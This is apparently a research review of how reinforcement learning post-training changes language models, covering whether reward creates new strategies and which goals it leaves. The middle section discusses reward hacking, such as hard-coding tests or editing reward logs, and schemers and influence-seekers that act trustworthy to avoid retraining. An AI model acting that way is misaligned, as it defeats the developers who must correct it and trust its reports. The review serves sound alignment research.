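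Their main claim is that reward narrows a model's range only when fine-tuning comes first. After just four billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions to the training problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had already seen how to solve these problems, so reinforcement learning could do little more than refine what it had learned.

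This is weak evidence for new strategies. Raising the chance of a solution from 0.5% to 10% per attempt lifts pass@32 from 15% to 97%, and the base model would have found that solution with a few hundred attempts. The main results also exclude some runs from the earliest checkpoints that failed to improve. Prior fine-tuning can't fully explain narrowing, because Yue and colleagues saw it in a pretrained Qwen model that they had not fine-tuned first, though they used up to 256 attempts.

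In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model must already succeed before an outcome reward can teach it anything. They rewarded models only for producing a particular movie quotation. A model that began with a success rate of about 3.5% learned to produce it after some 40 steps without progress, while one that began at about 0.5% never learned. They could teach behavior that a model almost never produced by using an outcome reward that gave partial credit based on how close the output came to the target. The easy problems in the grammar experiment may have played a similar role, since they made up 60% of the training set and the model could earn reward on them without any shortcuts.

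### Boolean circuits in Qwen3-4B

A macro in the grammar is a fixed string of letters, so the small model may have memorized which strings to replace. To test for something more general, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to simplify circuits of logic gates. They replaced the gates' names with arbitrary tokens and fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. Then they applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

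Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solution fit within the limit, but it rarely solved those whose ordinary solution exceeded it, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterward, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits that required skipping one, two, three and four steps, respectively. All of these solutions used a valid macro, and none relied on an invalid step.

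Variable names changed from problem to problem, so memorized strings would not have helped. In all 42 circuits where the two macros required in training were relevant, the model applied them correctly. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also applied a third macro, which turns "X or (Y xor Y)" into X, although no demonstration had included it and no training problem had required it. All three macros remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model did not use a different kind of simplification, from "(X and Y) or X" to X, in any of the 11 circuits that allowed it.

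The learned procedure thus transferred to a closely related task but no further. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports a more severe limit, finding that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training task and still fall back on a brittle alternative in other domains. We can also be less certain here than in the grammar that the macros were new. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data surely covered Boolean algebra, and fine-tuning taught the model what each disguised gate does, so it may have recognized some of the simplifications.

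### Rare moves in chess

Chess also lets researchers examine individual steps, because each position has a short list of legal moves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving. They then trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. For one model with 50 million parameters, they estimated the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning.

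On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Training also changed different positions in different ways. The simplest form of reweighting is uniform sharpening, which makes every likely move more likely according to one formula, and the best fit of this kind explained only 17% of the change in the model's move probabilities.

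Shen and colleagues describe the promoted moves as "nearly absent" before training, but 5% is a generous threshold for that description. A move with a 4% probability has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. For the larger models, pass@16 on whole puzzles stayed nearly flat during training. These results show rare steps becoming preferred ones, which both sides of the debate can accept. The trained models also considered more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves, so better moves don't necessarily imply longer plans.

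### Longer training and ProRL

Most experiments may stop too early for new strategies to appear. In the 2025 ProRL project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues produced the long-trained 1.5-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier. According to Wu and colleagues, the training combined GRPO with a KL penalty, periodic replacement of the reference model, and several techniques to keep the model's output varied. Liu and colleagues concluded that long training enabled the models to solve problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that they found the models' abilities kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others.

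Wu and colleagues, four of whom also wrote ProRL, counted more losses than gains for the second version of the model, but 39 of its 48 gains were outside mathematics. An earlier version kept its lead on three puzzles, including BoxNet.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained another model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone for only 200 steps. Its BoxNet score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024, so this kind of expansion does not require long training. The same training reduced the number of AIME 2024 problems the model could solve with many attempts. The gains tend to come on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds, and mathematics benchmarks contain fewer such tasks.

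### Agents that search

All the tasks so far involve a single uninterrupted response or a fixed puzzle. An agent that uses tools can act on what it finds. To learn the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may have to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore propose PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and gave it a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. The reward was 1 for an exact match with the correct answer. Half of the training questions required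 comparing two things that the agent could look up separately. The other half were bridge questions, like the one about the director, in which the second search depends on the first. As a control, they used a set of mathematics problems that were absent from training and were attempted without the tool.

With 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt, the models solved these numbers of questions out of 100:

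| Question type | Base model | After RL | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (control) | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what the agent can do, mainly because of their results on the bridge questions. The trained model did slightly worse than the base model on these questions with one attempt, 33.5% against 36.3%, but overtook it as the number of attempts grew. In the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, the base model instead catches up with the trained model as attempts increase.

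A gain of five questions and a loss of one is too small a difference to support this conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. Six questions also switched between solved and unsolved in the control. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the base model. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, a split that would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the base model solved 84 comparison questions when limited to one search, which would cut the net gain on comparison questions from four to two. A model that fails a question 64 times could still have a success rate of up to 4.6% per attempt.

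The comparison with imitation is somewhat firmer. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions. Ten bridge questions were solved by only one of the two models, and the reward-trained model solved nine of them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The gap partly reflects harm from imitation, since the fine-tuned copy solved four fewer bridge questions than the base model.

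The five gained questions suggest that training changed how the model used what it found in its first search. Each time, the base model found the paragraph with the linking name but failed to use the name properly in a second search. The trained model began with nearly the same search, then copied the name directly into the second. Zhai and colleagues call this mechanism reweighting, though they also call the result an expansion of capability.

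### What counts as new

People on the reweighting side reply to all these results that the model could already produce any finite text before reinforcement learning. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, however small. "New" can therefore only mean too rare to find in a certain number of attempts.

Cheng and colleagues support this reply with a theorem. They treat a language model as first choosing a strategy from a fixed list and then carrying it out. Pass@k can rise at large k without any new strategies when training makes rare but valid ones more common. Suppose a model picks a working strategy once in 5,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 200. With 1,024 attempts, its chance of solving the problem rises from about 19% to 99%.

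They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers took an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model would never have used binary search on that problem.

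How rare a behavior must be to count as new varies widely. The last column gives the highest chance per attempt that the earlier model could still have had, using 95% confidence where the test depends on sampling:

| Study | What counts as new | Highest remaining chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approach absent from 16 answers | 17% |
| Shen and colleagues | Move with a probability below 5% | 5% |
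| Zhai and colleagues | Question unsolved in 64 attempts | 4.6% |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Problem unsolved in 1,024 attempts | 0.3% |

Much of the dispute is therefore about wording. Abdulsalam and colleagues think that reward assembles strategies from pieces the base model already has, rather than inventing them from nothing, and Wu and colleagues allow that training can make practically invisible solutions accessible. Someone who calls this "building a strategy" and someone who calls it "amplifying a rare one" may expect exactly the same behavior from the trained model.

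Some of the disagreement is factual, though. One question is whether the base model already had the complete procedure or only its parts. The grammar experiment provides the clearest evidence on this, because the shortcuts were absent from the pretraining data and the complete solutions did not appear in thousands of attempts. Another question is how often outcome reward produces new procedures. Yang's study of released models found almost no new steps in physics and mathematics, so the grammar result may show what outcome reward can do under favorable conditions more than what it usually does.

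The answer matters to a developer who wants to find bad strategies before training amplifies them. With a hundred samples from the base model, the developer would almost certainly see a habit that appears in 5% of attempts but miss a complete strategy that appears in fewer than one in 5,500. The samples might still contain some of the steps from which training could assemble that strategy.

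## Competing accounts of the goals that reward training leaves

A developer could know every strategy a trained model uses without knowing what the model uses them for. A coding agent might hard-code test answers out of habit, to make the tests pass, or to get reward from the grader. The score would be the same in each case, but the agent's behavior could differ greatly if the grader changed. Researchers disagree about which explanation will usually be right.

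### Reward as a shaper of habits

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the best-known argument that trained systems will not want reward. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the press does not strengthen any thought about it. A robot that later learns what the button does might have a reason to leave it alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

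Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors approaching red objects as much as pursuing reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

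Turner's claim is about "reward optimizers", which he defines narrowly as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. An agent that edits a test because it expects the grader to accept the edit is reward-seeking as this report uses the term, but it may not meet Turner's definition.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025), Turner acknowledged that language models weaken one part of his argument. He had thought that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, before a system had a concept of reward. But language models learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary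 reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He would be proven wrong if a system, without instructions or demonstrations to do so, chose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the signal itself.

Turner classifies most reward hacking, including hard-coding, as finding unintended solutions rather than pursuing the reward signal. One commenter replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, and Turner agreed. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the essay's title suggests, because a model that wants its work to count as solved will do much of what a reward-seeker does until it gets a chance to alter the reward itself. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the difference. A remark about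 getting a higher reward could reflect loose wording, imitation of stories about AI, a means to some other aim, or the model's actual goal.

### Reward as the choice of a character

A related view also holds that reward does not become the goal, but it explains the model's behavior by a character the model learned from text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires some model of what the people in it believe and want. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of the behavior users see. To predict the effect of training on a particular response to a prompt, they ask what sort of character would respond that way.

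Their best evidence is that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. When researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also expressed, in unrelated conversations, a desire to harm people. Training on essentially the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. A programmer who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is probably malicious, while one who writes them on request may just be helpful. Turner's account allows for this difference, since habits depend on context, but it gives less reason to expect a coding habit to affect conversations about other subjects.

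The character account of goals is close to the reweighting view. On this account, reward makes the model more likely to play one of the characters it could already play, so its goals should resemble those of people, fictional characters or AI systems in the pretraining text. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior this explains. Neural networks have learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without any human text from which to learn a character. Marks and colleagues think much larger reinforcement learning runs could similarly build goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from the Assistant character, though they saw no sign of their account weakening in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

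One of their experiments shows how a preference can extend beyond the character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability question (heads) and a request to help poison a city's water (tails). The model had to continue the user's text rather than answer as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it strongly favored the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model was typically close to even.

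Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility between a model that only plays characters and one that has an independent goal. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, and the model learns to switch characters until it finds one that holds the user's attention. The system as a whole could then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it. The reward would have added a goal through a simple mechanism for selecting among existing characters. The model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained similarly learned to choose between two methods it already knew.

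### A causal graph of motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research present a framework that covers both habits and goals. They treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions predicted to bring about some result, which can be as modest as closing an open bracket. They use the word "motivation" to predict behavior and do not claim that anything inside the network resembles a desire.

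A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. To work out which patterns do, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the graph runs:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

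Deployment here means the period when the AI does useful work, inside or outside the company that built it. An AI can aim for any point on the graph, and quite different aims can lead to the same high reward.

Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment or a close cause of it, such as reward. A reward-seeking agent will pass even faulty tests and flatter the reward model, because both raise its reward. Schemers pursue a more distant goal that influence helps them reach. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible decades from now must keep its influence until then, so it too has a reason to earn high reward during training. The third possibility is a kludge, a mix of motives that are mostly for things that lead to reward. It might combine a drive to pass tests, a drive to please the reward model, and a few rote rules for the remaining cases. With the right balance, an agent with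 such a mix could earn as much reward as a single-minded reward-seeker.

The motive that the developer intended will often earn less reward than some other motives. For example, an agent that only wants correct code loses reward whenever a test is wrong. Mallen and Shlegeris think this counts against the intended motive but doesn't rule it out, because training rarely reaches the maximum possible reward. They note that many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them.

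The graph also shows why the reward a motive leads to can depend on which actions are available. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. As long as passing tests is the best way to raise that number, this motive leads to high reward. If the agent finds a way to edit the log without changing the reward used in training, it will do that instead of passing tests, and training will no longer favor the motive.

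Mallen and Shlegeris give one reason to expect general motives to displace bundles of narrower ones. When training introduces an unfamiliar kind of task, a bundle has no motive suited to it, but the model may already be able to predict what the grader will reward. Patterns that use this ability will succeed first and gain influence. But this argument depends on varied rewards. If a developer uses only a few types of grader, one motive for each may be enough.

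### What decides between equally rewarded motives

If two motives produce the same actions throughout training, an outcome reward can't distinguish them. Each motive is equally common among successes and failures, so on average GRPO doesn't reinforce one over the other. Which one the model ends up with depends on the prior, mostly what pretraining made likely. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged.

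The strength of credit matters when motives differ in how much reward they earn. Suppose ordinary problem-solving begins 99 times as common as reward-seeking, and each round of training multiplies each motive's share in proportion to its success rate. If reward-seeking succeeds 60% of the time and ordinary problem-solving 50%, reward-seeking becomes more common after 26 rounds. If reward-seeking succeeds only 51% of the time, this takes 233 rounds. If the success rates are equal, their relative shares never change. Weak credit or short training would thus leave a model close to its pretrained mixture of motives, while strong credit could change that mixture greatly if one motive earns more than another.

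Mallen and Shlegeris also use "prior" for several influences that do not come directly from pretraining. Simplicity may favor a single goal that applies everywhere, such as reward-seeking or scheming, while speed may favor habits, which need less reasoning. Scheming may also be more likely because so many long-term goals could lead to it. A commenter objected that the number of possible goals proves nothing without evidence about what neural networks tend to learn. The objection seems right to us as far as it goes, because a network could represent countless long-term goals and still be far more likely to learn a simple habit.

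The order of events in training could also matter. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a rich-get-richer process, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that is penalized early in training for a crude form of cheating and then may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. They acknowledge that their graph would predict such a model's motives poorly, because it covers a single episode and omits what came before.

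### Varieties of fitness-seeking

A model could aim for things near the middle of the graph other than reward. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen distinguishes several similar motives. A model might seek reward for the whole episode, or only the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow that action, usually with later rewards discounted. When an episode has one reward at the end and no discounting, every action has the same return, so ordinary outcome training would produce the same behavior from either motive, though a model that seeks only the return on its current action might be less likely to cooperate with its own later actions.

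A deployment influence-seeker aims to keep its current patterns shaping the AI's behavior. Mallen describes a test to distinguish it from a reward-seeker, in which developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept even if the developers will then retrain it, while an influence-seeker should refuse so that it isn't found out. If developers keep retraining any model that accepts, however, they may end up with an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers.

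Mallen thinks fitness-seeking has an advantage over scheming because a schemer must also reason that reward is worth pursuing only while it serves the long-term goal. If the model never has occasion to forgo reward during training, it may lose this extra reasoning and simply pursue reward. But he notes that an influence-seeker could lose its willingness to give up reward in the same way. Inspection by developers might preserve both motives, since each gives the model a reason to look trustworthy.

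By May 2026, Mallen judged in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that the misbehavior of current models increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. His examples include hard-coding tests, training on test data and playing down problems in finished work. He still called the pattern somewhat incoherent and expected real models to have mixed motives. The examples are also consistent with a collection of separate habits, so they are stronger evidence for the broad idea that models try to score well than for any one type of fitness-seeker.

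His main qualification is that motives may change after training ends. A deployed reward-seeker might find strong evidence that no one is scoring it. It could then act as though it might still be in training, fall back on other motives, or reflect on what to pursue, with results that are hard to predict. If one copy of the model settled on an ambitious long-term goal, it might pass that goal to other copies through shared memory or files.

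Oliver Habryka criticized the original behavioral selection model for leaving out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen has since accepted that reflection might be the dominant influence. If they are right, reward could completely determine a model's motives at the end of training and still not determine what the model later pursues. There is little direct evidence yet about how reflection would change a trained model's goals.

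### When reward-seeking would spread

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns part of the selection argument into mathematics. In this toy model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about what earns reward or does not. Let p be the share of attempts that do. The reward-seeking skill S is the average reward of those attempts, and the local skill L is the average reward of the rest. Then

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

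Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking (p) and succeed 60% of the time (S), while the rest rely on local skill and succeed 20% of the time (L). The expected reward is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.20, or 20.4%. Reward-seeking attempts make up 2.9% of the successes but only 0.5% of the failures, so training raises their share. But the other 99% of attempts train the local skill, so reward-seeking has to spread before L catches up with S. If L reaches 60% while p is still 1%, reward-seeking attempts make up 1% of both successes and failures, and training no longer raises their share.

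The race depends on how quickly training changes each quantity. *Physics of RL* calls this learnability, written here as a, and tracks the log-odds of each quantity, which for p means the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If training follows the gradient of expected reward, the log-odds change at these rates:

reward-seeking share: aₚ × p(1 − p) × (S − L)

reward-seeking skill: aₛ × p × S(1 − S)

local skill: aₗ × (1 − p) × L(1 − L)

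If both are equally learnable, the local skill's log-odds initially rise 40 times as fast as those of the reward-seeking share. By the time L has climbed from 20% to 60%, p has risen only from 1% to about 1.02%, even though reward-seeking began with three times the local skill's success rate. If S stays at 60%, the reward-seeking share would have to be about 55 times as learnable as the local skill to reach half of all attempts by the time L reaches 60%.

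Reward-seeking could also win without an initial advantage if its skill improved fast enough. This is harder when reward-seeking is rare, because a 1% share provides little practice. If S and L start out equal, the reward-seeking skill has to be 99 times as learnable to improve at the same rate at first.

Varied training can supply the missing speed. Suppose a model trains on N environments at once, and progress on one also produces a fraction c of that progress on each of the others. The effective learnability is then a × (1 + (N − 1)c). Knowing how one project's files are arranged may not help elsewhere, but asking what the grader wants could help almost everywhere. The table below uses the same starting skills, with c = 0.5 for the reward-seeking share and no transfer at all for local skill:

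| Starting share of reward-seeking | Learnability advantage needed | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 times | 10 |
| 1% | 55 times | 110 |
| 0.1% | 541 times | 1,081 |

A starting share one tenth as large requires roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern, an almost straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held in simulations where the environments varied in difficulty and in similarity to one another. The absolute numbers above mean little, because no one has measured these quantities in a real training run.

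Varied training favors reward-seeking in this example largely because local skill is assumed to transfer poorly. If local skill transferred as well as reward-seeking, extra environments would speed up both equally. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably transfers well too. If the main alternative to reward-seeking is general competence rather than a collection of local tricks, varied training may favor competence instead.

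Several other assumptions are unrealistic, as the post acknowledges. It sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, treats the tendency to seek reward as a single quantity, adds up transfer between environments linearly and lets either approach reach perfect reward. It also assumes that practice at one approach doesn't improve the other, although an agent that has worked out what a test checks still needs to know how to program. If local skill also improved reward-seeking, reward-seeking would spread more easily. The equations also describe smooth average changes, but if 1% of attempts were reward-seeking, 92% of groups of eight attempts would contain none.

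Another commenter thought the model should include how much training and computation it takes to learn and use each skill. One general skill might take less than hundreds of local ones, which would favor reward-seeking. But if success also requires the local skill in every environment, reasoning about reward only adds to the total. A third objection was that the model conflates whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can act on. An agent could plan carefully while taking the grading rule as fixed, or learn to tamper with grading by trial and error without any plan.

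*Physics of RL* proposes testing the model on language models fine-tuned to have a known starting share and a known difference in skill. Until someone does so, the model's most useful result is that a rare tendency to reason about reward can become dominant if it helps on many tasks, transfers better than the alternatives and receives enough credit before ordinary skill catches up.

### What each account predicts

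The accounts are hard to tell apart while a model keeps earning the same reward in the same setting, but they predict different behavior when conditions change. The table combines Turner's habits with mixed bundles of motives because their predictions are nearly the same. Some entries go beyond what the accounts' authors have stated, and the prediction for a reward-seeker that sees no grader is especially uncertain.

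| What training left | Developers announce a new grading rule | The model meets a new setting with no visible grader | Later training rewards different behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits or a mixed bundle | Old behavior mostly continues until new rewards change it | Behavior appears where the setting resembles training and is patchy elsewhere | Behavior changes in the situations that training covers and may persist in others |
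| A character learned from text | The model does what that character would do on hearing the rule | The same traits appear, even in situations that training never covered | Traits may shift broadly, depending on what the new behavior implies about the character |
| Reward-seeking | Behavior changes quickly if the model believes the announcement | The model may act as if it could still be in training, or fall back on other motives | Behavior changes quickly, but the motive can remain |
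| Influence-seeking | The model follows the rule unless doing so would lead developers to replace it | The model keeps up whatever behavior will keep it in use | The model adapts, and the motive is hard to detect or remove |
| Scheming | The model follows the rule while that serves its long-term goal | The model seeks lasting power when it judges that it can succeed | The model adapts to protect its goal, though the goal may wither if it never affects behavior |

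## How amplifying rare steps can produce new long-horizon conduct

Whatever motive training leaves a model with, the model can act on it over a long task only if it gets many steps right in a row. Reweighting can have a surprisingly large effect on such tasks. At any single step, training may only make common choices more common, while over the whole task the model begins to do something its base model would never have done in practice.

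### Fifty ordinary choices

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the base model makes the right choice at each step half the time, and one wrong choice ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

A developer who drew a billion samples would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a success. Now suppose training raises the chance of the right choice at each step to 95%. The chance of completing the task becomes

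0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7%. No step was new, and none became even twice as likely, but the completed task became about 87 trillion times as likely. By the definition of effective support, the model has gained a new behavior made entirely of old ones.

Improbability alone doesn't make a behavior new, though. If each step offers two equally likely options, every sequence of 50 choices has about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, so the base model produces a sequence that improbable every time it runs. Training matters because it makes the sequences that complete the task common.

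Measures that average over steps can miss this change. The base model makes each choice in a successful attempt with probability one half, so the attempt's perplexity per choice under the base model is 2, the same as for the base model's failures. Successful attempts would therefore look ordinary on the perplexity test that Yue and colleagues used.

### Too rare to reward

The calculation does not show how training would raise the rate from 50% to 95%. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gets no information about which steps help, and at the starting rate essentially every group would fail on the 50-step task. On a five-step task, the same model succeeds 3.1% of the time, so a group of eight attempts contains a success about 22% of the time.

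The table gives the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds:

| Task length | 50% reliable at each step | 90% reliable | 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 22% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 steps | 0.8% | 97% | over 99% |
| 20 steps | 0.0008% | 65% | 97% |
| 50 steps | about 7 in 10¹⁵ | 4% | 47% |

Larger groups help only a little, because at 50% reliability each extra step doubles the number of attempts needed.

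*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can stall a real training run. The model had to work out the result of applying four string functions in a row, and its accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. A second model first learned from worked examples of combined functions, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half as many training tokens.

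Progress can also be sudden once successes begin to appear. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate moving objects, with a reward only when a program passed every test. Its success rate jumped near training step 200. The trained model could combine skills it had learned separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

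### Climbing from short tasks to long ones

A curriculum, which is a training schedule that moves from easy tasks to harder ones, can get a model past the threshold because the model doesn't have to solve the longest tasks at its initial reliability. In the example, training on five-step tasks might raise the reliability of each step to 90%. A 20-step task would then produce a success in 65% of groups, up from about one group in 130,000. If training on 20-step tasks raised reliability to 95%, nearly half of all groups would contain a success on the 50-step task.

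Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tried this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They linked grade-school math problems into chains, so that the answer to one problem became a number in the next, and rewarded only the final answer. The model trained for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they used the same amount of computation to train on single problems alone, on five-problem chains alone, and on a random mix of all five lengths. Accuracy on new problems was as follows:

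| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Random mix | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

The model made most of its gain on five-problem chains before it had trained on any, reaching 9.2% accuracy by the end of the four-problem stage. The trained model also did better than the original on chains of six to eight problems, which were longer than any in training, and it still did better when both had 128 attempts.

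Missing reward doesn't fully explain why the alternatives failed. At 3.6% accuracy, a group of eight attempts at a five-problem chain would contain a success about 25% of the time if all chains were equally hard. The model probably solved a few chains fairly often and most of them almost never, which would leave fewer useful groups, but some reward was available. The random mix's failure is more puzzling because about a fifth of its tasks were single problems that the model could already solve, yet it ended up far worse on chains than with no training. Something else seems to have gone wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence that the order of the tasks made the difference.

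Motwani and colleagues also prove, for a simplified version of the problem, that the number of attempts needed for a reliable update grows exponentially with task length if training starts at full length, but only in proportion to length with a curriculum. The proof assumes that the model masters each length before moving on and doesn't forget what it has learned. Mastery is demanding, since a model must get each step right about 98.6% of the time to finish a 50-step task half the time.

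In further experiments, Motwani and colleagues found that training on more short chains and fewer long ones could reach about the same accuracy as training on equal amounts of data at every length, though it took more computation.

### Combining functions the model already knows

A curriculum assumes that a model that has learned to combine a few steps will go on to combine more. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 string functions, such as one that deletes repeated neighboring letters. They gave the functions meaningless names and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each one from its name alone. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final string, and tested it on functions left out of the GRPO training.

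Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single-function problems to about 90%, but accuracy stayed near zero on problems that combined three functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model had trained on neither. On five-function problems, the trained model beat the starting model by 4 percentage points when each had one attempt, and by about 25 when each had 1,024. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs never exceeded 2.6% accuracy on three-function problems.

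The model's mistakes also changed. Before reinforcement learning, they usually came from ignoring that one function was nested inside another or misreading how the two fitted together. Afterward the model stopped ignoring the nesting, and its most common mistake was applying a single function incorrectly. This looks like a general procedure for working through nested functions, and it carried over to Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training on string pairs raised accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned Countdown's basic skills, but a model without those skills failed completely.

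Before reinforcement learning, however, the model could already solve some two-function problems, and it solved most of them when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning made this occasional ability reliable and extended it to longer problems. This may explain an apparent conflict with the results of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose model learned to chain problems only if it had already seen chains of two. Their reinforcement learning used only chains of three to five, so a model that had never seen a chain may have succeeded too rarely to learn from the reward, while Yuan and colleagues' model succeeded often enough from the start.

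### When mastered parts are not enough

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes predicting what reinforcement learning will do by measuring how often a model already produces complete solutions and how reliably it can carry out each part when told which part to do. These measurements distinguish three regimes. In the amplification regime, the model already produces complete solutions, and training makes them common. In the composition-limited regime, the model can carry out each part but rarely or never combines them. In the acquisition-limited regime, complete solutions are also rare or absent, and the model lacks at least one of the parts.

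Qu tested this on five-digit strings with two operations. One rotates the string by a place, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. Each problem combined two to four operations and used both kinds. Three small models received different fine-tuning and then the same GRPO training, which rewarded only attempts in which every step was correct. The table shows success per attempt on new problems before and after GRPO:

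| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
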